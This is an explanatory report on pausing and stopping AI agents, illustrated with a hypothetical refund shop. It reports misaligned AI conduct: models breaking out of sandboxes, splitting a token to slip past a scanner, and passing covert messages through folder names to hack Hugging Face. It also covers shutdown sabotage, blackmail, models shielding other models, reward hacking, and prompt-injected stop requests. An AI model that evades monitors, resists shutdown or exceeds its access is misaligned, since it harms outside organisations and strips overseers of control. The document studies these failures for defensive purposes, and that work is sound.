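An operator that can't make an action reversible can often delay when it becomes final. Railway's 48-hour wait does this for deletions. The refund shop could hold each approved refund for 24 hours before sending the money. If every decision were wrong and staff noticed after 12 hours, they could cancel 3,600 payments and save $144,000. Every honest customer would also wait an extra day, so the shop might hold only refunds above $100.

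The agent must not be able to shorten the wait. If its payment key also let it release refunds early, it might do so to satisfy an impatient customer. The shop should give that power to a separate account that only staff can use.

A delay also helps only if someone notices the fault before the delay ends. A day is long enough to catch an agent that approves everything, but drift can take months to show up, and by then most of the wrong refunds will have reached customers' cards.

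## What happened when companies and AI developers paused their systems?

ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports on a 2026 survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, 74% of whom said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent because of governance failures. The main reasons were exposure of customers' data (31%), false statements or risks to the brand (22%) and a lack of auditability (16%).

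Sinch, which sells messaging and calling services to businesses, commissioned the survey. The survey's figure combines agents that companies shut down with agents they only rolled back, and doesn't show how long any agent was out of use. Few companies seem to have given up on the technology. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had agents in operation, so if both figures cover the whole sample, more than a third had stopped an agent at some point and still had one running. Almost all respondents (98%) were increasing their investment in AI.

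The share that had stopped an agent was higher, at 81%, among companies that claimed fully mature safeguards. This may mean that safeguards don't prevent failures. Daniel Morris of Sinch said that if governance were the fix, the most mature teams would roll back less. He also suggested that these companies may fail no more often but notice failures sooner because they monitor their agents better. Sinch has a commercial interest here, since Morris also argued that a company's communications supplier should provide many of the safety systems its engineers now build.

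The gap could also be due entirely to companies with mature safeguards running a few more agents. If every agent has a 10% chance of being shut down at some point, a company with 13 agents has about a 75% chance of shutting down at least one, and a company with 16 has about an 81% chance.

A count of shutdowns can't show which company is safer. Suppose the error rate of refund agents at two shops rises to 5%. The first shop has a control chart and pauses its agent after a day, losing an extra $8,640. The second notices nothing for 30 days and loses an extra $259,200. Only the first would report a shutdown to Sinch.

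### A misprinted price at Who Gives A Crap

*Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an AI agent that was shut down after a single conversation. In July 2026, Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription, told a customer by e-mail that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The company had meant to write 48 rolls, so the e-mail announced a rise of 111% per roll instead of 5%. When the customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price and apologised for the unclear messaging.

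A spokesperson told the news site SmartCompany that Who Gives A Crap had "immediately shut down" the agent, sent the customer a correction, and found and addressed the cause. The company was still deciding what part AI would play in customer support.

Stopping the agent was an easy precaution against more false answers, but the original mistake was in the company's own e-mail. The agent might also have misinformed other people about the price rise. Mitchell doesn't mention a review of the agent's earlier conversations, which would have made this a "vacation" and not just a shutdown.

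Mitchell compares the case with one at Facebook in April 2026. An AI support agent told a customer it was passing his request to a human and gave him a case number. When he challenged it, the agent admitted that it had made up the number and had not created a ticket. The article does not describe a shutdown at Facebook.

### OpenAI's long-running model

AI developers have published much more than ordinary businesses about why they paused their systems and what they changed. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company later stopped its staff from using the model.

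In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, following the rules of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, its internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment that was supposed to keep it off outside sites, and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

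In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

OpenAI paused all internal use of this model. It doesn't say when the pause began or ended, but when it disclosed the pause on 20 July, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks. In the meantime, the company built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

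OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for taking the model offline and for its openness, but objected to how the company brought it back. He argued that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get around restrictions and do little to reduce its tendency to make them. In his view, a person who kept making such attempts would be permanently locked out.

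OpenAI did retrain the model, so the criticism is slightly too broad. But better memory for instructions helps only if the model broke the rules because it forgot them. Forgetting doesn't explain the split token, since the model wrote at the time that it was trying to get past the scanner.

### Two days in July

One day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes an earlier two-day stop that didn't work.

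Many of the agents had no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. The trouble began in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, some of them had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

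On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents taking a test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. Agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI didn't find this out until July.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. The next day OpenAI took it offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also blocked the weaknesses it had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names.

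The stop followed much of the usual procedure for freezing an agent, but OpenAI accepts that it restarted the tests before it understood what the message board and the internet access meant for its ability to contain the agents. Staff had found the board on 27 June, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were.

The stop left two causes of the misbehavior in place. The first was the test, ExploitGym, which contained tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The second was the model, which OpenAI had trained while agents were using the first message board. Revoking a credential doesn't remove what a model has learned. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it gave an overpaying agent a new payment key and put it back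 to work that afternoon.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days, agents looking for ways to pass their test used tokens like these and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Perez cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from.

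OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's internal systems. The company did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July.

Fully stopping the agents took more than a week. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and initially cut off all outside network access for this kind of research. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. Six days later, on 29 July, they found and shut down another version from the same family that had still been handling a small amount of traffic.

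OpenAI had switched off some of its normal safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer. If those measurements hold up elsewhere, a shop using OpenAI's ordinary products would face a smaller risk of such attacks.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is itself reviewing the advice of 27 June and the stop on 5 July, which fall outside that period.

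### OpenAI's first training pause

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models meant for release. That pause lasted two weeks, OpenAI announced on 18 August.

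OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September.

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, which the company says "did not halt all research". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, likewise writes that the company paused "some aspects" of training. The incident had not affected OpenAI's products, and some research resumed fairly quickly under stricter controls, with safety work getting priority for the new, more secure systems.

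OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its sandboxes and separate risky work from the internet. It also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. It had already monitored many major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the attack took place. OpenAI also now rewards models during training for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. This addresses one of the causes that remained after the July restart.

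OpenAI tested whether a newer model would behave better by setting traps in the systems around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, went for the traps in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra, the company's next model, never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself and had been training against this kind of behaviour. It attributes Astra's conduct to several long-running projects, so the pause does not fully explain the improvement.

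OpenAI says the work caused great cost and delay but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up by pausing.

### Anthropic's tests and training environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day, the company had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

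Each test told Claude to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. In each incident a different model attacked a real organisation:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
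- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had considered whether the internet was real and talked itself out of the idea.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic stopped the tests about three months too late for that victim. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic had the records all along but had reviewed only a sample of such transcripts after the tests. It stopped the tests within a day of starting a proper review.

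On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic had resumed its internal and external cybersecurity tests by 31 August, less than six weeks after pausing them. It now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the model then still has a rule to follow instead of just a false statement.

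Anthropic also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks and rewards from which a model learns). Nolan describes this more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated automatic monitor.

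### Stopping the training that causes the trouble

Anthropic had intervened in training twice before that summer. In February 2026 it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the habits appeared, and changed the training environments. AI developers can undo what a model has learned by restoring an earlier copy.

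In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. New environments had been arriving faster than staff could check them, and some were teaching models to cheat. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them.

In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. An earlier copy, made before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Another language model simulated all the tools, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen on real computers. Anthropic also cautions that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour.

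If the result holds, pausing a test only prevents the next attack, while pausing and repairing faulty training makes attacks less likely in later models. But the April freeze can't have been thorough enough, because some flawed environments still got through. Anthropic's monitoring missed them, and the warnings were wrongly dismissed.

In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including one that has no legitimate solution.

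Both companies decided for themselves what to stop, when to restart it and how much to tell the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" to replace ad hoc decisions, and thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

### OpenAI's wider pause in September

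In September 2026, OpenAI announced a wider pause after the network fault that let a model in training reach the internet. Its new monitoring caught that problem within minutes, whereas in July an alert led OpenAI to its own agents only six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

The kill switch failed, so the summer's work had evidently improved OpenAI's ability to notice a problem more than its ability to stop one. In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, which addresses that weakness, but there is no public record yet of how it performs in an emergency.

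### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

The companies in these cases all stopped something, which is unusual among recorded AI incidents. Perez studied a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms. The copy predates the attack on Hugging Face. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under the same written rules. Perez removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm and found no stop of any kind in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or 80%.

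People and institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. An automatic technical cutoff, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32 cases.

The 80% figure and Sinch's survey count different things, so they can seem to conflict. Suppose a company's agent harms ten customers and the company shuts it down after the tenth. The survey would count that as one company that has stopped an agent. Perez's data could contain ten incidents without a stop, because a withdrawal doesn't count as a stop once the harm is complete.

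It is difficult to decide which withdrawals count as stops. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall, and the mall took its robots off duty within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, but does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. Both withdrawals came after the harm had happened, and both protected people who might have been hurt later.

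### What was missing

Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems, and judged that none was impossible to stop. In 340 cases somebody had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. OpenAI's decision to let the ExploitGym test run on 27 June would probably belong in this group.

In the remaining 632 cases, a stop was possible in principle. In 506 of them, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to order one. Perez's example is COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. In the other 126 cases, the necessary technology hadn't been built. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry because its cameras couldn't distinguish the lorry from the bright sky, and no existing system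 could have recognised the danger and stopped the car in time.

The balance depended heavily on the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Authority was missing | Technology was missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Informational, such as defamation | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

In Perez's category of systems that act by themselves over several steps, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. But the category includes self-driving cars and robots, and only six of those 30 cases involved software agents. Six cases are weak evidence that the operator of a refund agent should worry mainly about building better switches.

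### Limits of the incident count

The database contains only reported incidents, most of them recent and visible. If the refund shop paused its agent after an hour and repaid a few customers, the case would probably never appear in the database. The true share of harmful systems that someone stops could therefore be well above 20%.

The two language models also disagreed fairly often. Their answers matched in 80% of cases on what stopped a system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when most answers fall into one category, as they did here. Perez resolved the disagreements using rules fixed in advance, and reports that deciding the contested cases the other way would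 raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

Agreement between the models didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Perez picked 24 difficult or important cases on which they had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the answer in five.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is the weakest part of the study. Perez has no figure for how well the models agreed on it, and one rule strongly affects the result. Perez counts deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, because no adequate duty to remove it existed, but also notes that platforms can't reliably screen out such content beforehand. A reader who gave more weight to that difficulty would reclassify many of the 506 cases as missing technology.

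## Can an agent carry on despite a pause?

Perez's count records whether anyone stopped a harmful system. But an operator can order a stop and find refunds still going out an hour later. The simplest explanation is that something else is sending them, such as a sub-agent, a second copy of the agent or a job it scheduled the night before. A more worrying explanation is that the agent acted to avoid the stop. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by obeying a stop order from someone who had no right to give it.

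### Work that continues elsewhere

Work can continue after a pause, even if no agent resists, when the pause misses a sub-agent. Suppose the refund agent hands one request in ten to a sub-agent with its own payment key. If the shop revokes only the main agent's key, the sub-agent can still decide 30 requests an hour. If all its decisions are wrong, the shop loses another $1,200 an hour. OpenAI had a similar problem after the attack on Hugging Face, when it found a version of one model still running six days after staff reported shutting down the whole model family.

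Second copies often come from ordinary reliability features. Many programs restart automatically when they stop responding, and this feature can treat a deliberate stop as a crash and restart the agent. The shop would have to switch off the automatic restart before stopping the agent.

The shop can prevent much of this by making each new process depend on the one that started it. If the sub-agent's credential works only while the main agent's does, revoking the main agent's credential stops both. Scheduled jobs can check a shared "paused" setting before they start, and not run if it is on or can't be read. None of this stops a task that the agent has already passed to another company's agent, such as a courier's agent that arranges returns. The shop would have to ask the courier to cancel it.

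### The off-switch game

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't finish its task once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would nevertheless do better by leaving its off switch alone.

The game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action and can take it immediately, bypassing the human. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to benefit the human but isn't certain whether the action would.

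Suppose the refund agent is considering whether to refund everyone who bought a certain kettle. The whole batch is faulty with probability 0.7. Refunding everyone is worth +10 to the shop if the batch is faulty and −10 if it isn't.

| The agent's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---:|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | No refunds | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect human | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |
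| Defer to a human who errs at rate *e* | 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* | 7 − 10*e* |

Deferring to a manager who never makes mistakes is worth 7, compared with 4 for acting at once, because she blocks the bad refunds and lets the good ones through. If she is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 7 − 10*e*, so it is better than acting at once only when *e* is below 0.3. Deferring is worth 5 if she is wrong 20% of the time. If she is wrong 40% of the time, it is worth 3, and the agent would serve the shop better by bypassing her.

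The threshold of 0.3 is also the agent's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the agent should defer only if the human errs less often than the agent would. An agent that is 99% sure of its action should defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the agent is completely certain, deferring is best only if the human never errs. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

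The example assumes both kinds of human error are equally common, but they have different effects. If the manager blocks a share *b* of good actions and misses a share *m* of bad ones, deferring is worth 7 − 7*b* − 3*m*. If she approves everything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting at once, so the agent has no reason to bypass her. It has a reason only if she wrongly blocks good actions. In the Anthropic test of manual approval, people missed about 86% of dangerous commands. If the manager missed that share of bad actions, deferring would be better than acting at once only if she blocked fewer than about 6% of good ones.

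### What the game assumes

The result depends on the agent aiming to benefit the human. It does not apply to a refund agent that only tries to clear its queue, because being switched off always counts as a loss for that agent.

The agent's uncertainty must also roughly match how often it is wrong. If it is wrong 30% of the time but estimates 1%, it will bypass a manager whose judgement is much better than its own. Making an agent artificially unsure gives it more reason to defer but also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

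The agent gains from waiting for the human only if her decision depends on whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, the agent would learn nothing by waiting and could do at least as well by following its own best guess. In the model, her decision is also the only source of further information. If the agent had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate for itself and then decide. Finally, the game covers a single decision and ignores any loss from delay, whereas a refund agent makes 300 decisions an hour.

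*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original's mathematical assumptions about both are usually unrealistic. The extension still describes an agent that weighs expected values. Nobody can measure how sure a language model is of the shop's interests, so the game is better as a design goal than as a prediction of what today's agents will do.

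### Learning from interruptions

The off-switch game takes the agent's aims as given, but an agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. In a simplified version of their example, sorting earns a reward of 0.6 and carrying earns 1, because carrying matters more to the owner. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

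The owner still wants the boxes carried in, so the robot has learned the wrong lesson. It treated the interruptions as part of its job. An agent is safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. It should not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong show that whether interruptions affect what the robot learns depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value from the best action the robot could take next, even if someone forces it to take a different one. A forced return indoors therefore needn't lower the robot's estimate of the value of going outside. Sarsa, another method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions do affect the estimate. Sarsa must be modified to be safely interruptible.

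The proof holds only if the robot still gets enough uninterrupted experience to learn the task, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start. The guarantee describes what happens after unlimited experience. It also assumes that the owner chose the right rewards, and safe interruptibility won't correct them if they're wrong.

A refund agent whose model doesn't change between requests can't learn to avoid interruptions in this way. But a note in its memory that refunds above $100 tend to get held up might have a similar effect. If the shop used old cases to train a new model, deleting the interrupted ones might not help, because reviewers probably interrupted the difficult cases most often and the new model would learn mainly from easy ones.

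### The shutdown problem

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) defines the shutdown problem as building useful agents that do not resist being shut down. The difficulty is keeping the agent useful, because it is easy to build one that never resists if it also never does anything.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, one of Biyani's co-authors, has proved three theorems about this difficulty. According to Perez, they show that agents meeting fairly modest conditions for rational choice will often try to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to get someone to press it, even when they have to give something up to do so. Useful qualities such as patience can make this worse. Suppose a refund agent's only goal is to complete as many requests as possible. Spending five minutes avoiding a shutdown would mean completing 25 fewer requests, but staying on for another day would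 let it complete 7,200 more. An impatient agent might ignore tomorrow's requests, but it would also be worse at any job that takes more than a day.

Penalising the agent for ignoring a stop doesn't guarantee that it will obey. If it gets one point per request and loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop, it scores higher by ignoring the stop whenever more than 1,000 requests are at stake, which is 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. A penalty of a million points would raise that to about 139 days. Perez cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty on an ordinary scale can rule out disobedience. The stop command has to outrank every other goal, however many points are at stake.

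If compensation for being switched off earned the agent more points than working, it could gain by misbehaving until somebody switched it off. An earlier approach by Nate Soares and colleagues tried to balance the two rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this approach made a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off, which would leave it with no positive reason to keep the switch working.

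### Do current models resist shutdown?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Perez reports that in more than 100,000 trials, some of the 13 models tested sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Some did so despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

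In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team reproduced a version of the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached a less alarming conclusion. The model went straight on to the shutdown in only 7% of 1,000 runs, but the team counted any other response as non-compliance, including harmless ones such as trying to hand in its answers early. Compliance rose to 84% when the instructions warned the model in advance and told it to comply, and to 100% when they also made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths.

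Compliance stayed at 100% when the team told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run. The team concluded that the models had received conflicting orders with no clear priority between them. The models also often treated the situation as a possible trick. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

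Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried them and found them less effective than its own instructions. A commenter objected that the models were still reasoning that a shutdown would interfere with their task, and that operators can't write an instruction against every harmful conclusion that reasoning might lead to. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a model trying to finish a particular task and are not evidence of a general drive to survive, though they don't rule one out.

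Either explanation should worry an operator. Real instructions often conflict, and the refund agent's might tell it both to clear the queue by midnight and to stop when asked. The shop should say which instruction takes priority, but the wording and placement matter. Perez reports that most models in Palisade's tests became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. DeepMind put its successful version in the user's message.

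Conflicting orders may not explain every result. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials where the two had a history of working well together. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts had not stressed the importance of completing any task. A test scenario is a poor guide to how often this would happen in real use, but an operator can easily avoid giving one agent control of another's off switch.

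### Stop requests in the middle of real work

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models in more ordinary conditions. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing software tasks, then asked a model to respond. The tasks came from two standard test sets, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. Seven models each faced 50 tasks from each source, with six kinds of request inserted at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests.

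When told to stop, the models could comply, delay, refuse, or check the instruction's digital signature to confirm that it came from the authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three.

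Even low rates matter to an operator with many agents. If each of 100 agents independently had a 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop, the chance that at least one carried on would be about 26%. At 1%, it would be about 63%.

Models sometimes checked the signature, confirmed that the request was genuine, and kept working anyway. These cases made up about 61% of the failures on SWE-chat. Some models explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. A warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget and must stop could even prompt it to hurry on with the task. Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

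In most failures on the two standard sets, the model issued its next command without openly refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. The refund shop should check for new payments after a stop instead of relying on the agent's reply.

The tests recorded what each model proposed to do, and the researchers blocked any commands it issued. They don't show whether a model would tamper with a real switch or try to prevent a stop request. They cover only software work, and the models may have recognised some of them as tests. Two other models that judged the transcripts easily identified the standard tasks as tests, but rated the SWE-chat ones about the same as transcripts of real use.

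### Stops from the wrong person

An agent that always stops when asked is also a problem, because the request may come from a stranger. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because someone had changed his display name to match the owner's. Anyone who did this to the refund agent could leave the shop with no agent to handle its 300 requests an hour.

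Biyani and colleagues planted false stop requests in files and database results that agents read during their tasks. The table compares how the models responded to false and real requests, all on Terminal-Bench. The false requests came without a signature check.

| Model | Ignored real stops, with signature check | Ignored real stops, no signature check | Obeyed false stops |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
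| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that ignored the most real stops also resisted the false ones best. Some of the apparent disobedience in the third column may therefore be reasonable caution about an unverified message. Fable 5 ignored 23% of real stops when it couldn't verify them and none when it could. Qwen still ignored 11.7% when the check was available, often calling the request suspicious without verifying it. Each model received only 32 false stops, so small differences between models mean little.

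The shop could reduce both errors by accepting stop orders only through a channel that customers can't write to. It should treat the text of a complaint as evidence about a kettle, never as an order from a manager.

### Stopping someone else's agent

A website owner may want to stop somebody else's agent but have no access to its model, harness or credentials. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether text on a web page could stop such an agent. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal data or spreading misinformation. The second page the agent visits contains a message meant to halt it.

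The researchers compared four kinds of message, excluding runs in which the agent had already refused the harmful request. A message chosen by a learning program halted agents immediately in 47% of the remaining runs on average, and a handwritten command to stop did so in 46%. A legal warning worked in 23%, and a string of text optimised on another model worked in less than 4%.

The averages combine very different results. The learned message halted one version of an agent built on Grok-4.3 in 98% of runs. Across all four messages, the average halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma4, an open model from Google. An attacker can also instruct an agent to ignore such messages. With those instructions, the share of all runs in which the learned message halted a Grok-4.3 agent fell from 71% to 31%.

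The messages stopped harmless agents too. An agent built on GPT-5.2 normally completed 79% of a set of legitimate tasks. It completed 22% with the learned message on the page and less than 1% with the handwritten command. Lee and colleagues suggest placing such messages only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payment forms. An online shop that did this would still turn away many customers whose agents were trying to buy something.

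A website owner would probably get worse results than these in practice, because the benchmark ensured that every agent still running received the message. The researchers also ran each combination only once. The refund shop has no reason to rely on a message to pause its own agent when it can revoke the payment key.

### A stop that doesn't depend on the agent

In practice, a stop must work without the agent's cooperation. Perez argues that it must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. The model only produces text, so once the payment system rejects the refund agent's key, the agent cannot issue refunds with that key, whether the model's output accepts the stop order, overlooks it or calls for finishing the queue first.

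The shop can still ask the agent to stop, since a cooperative agent may finish a payment in progress and leave the records in order. But the shop should set a short deadline and then cut off access, whatever the agent replies. With a 30-second deadline, the agent could make two or three more refunds, which would cost the shop about $100 if all were wrong.

The rule is harder to follow when an agent can obtain new powers. OpenAI's agents had created administrator accounts on its internal systems, and the coding agent at PocketOS found a token that nobody had meant to give it. An agent may gain access to a control it couldn't reach before, so the operator has to keep testing the separation. The rule also gives the operator no power over a copy of the agent running on someone else's computers.

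A person or a monitor must also decide to use an outside switch, and an agent might influence that decision. Perez describes an Anthropic experiment in which leading models in a simulated company faced shutdown and blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. The scenario was artificial, but an agent could influence a manager more quietly by leaving its failures out of a report. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could pass their test perfectly by manipulating its operator into never requesting a shutdown. The refund shop should therefore base its decision to pause on records the agent can't edit, such as the payment provider's statements and complaints that customers send directly to staff.

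## When can a paused agent go back to work?

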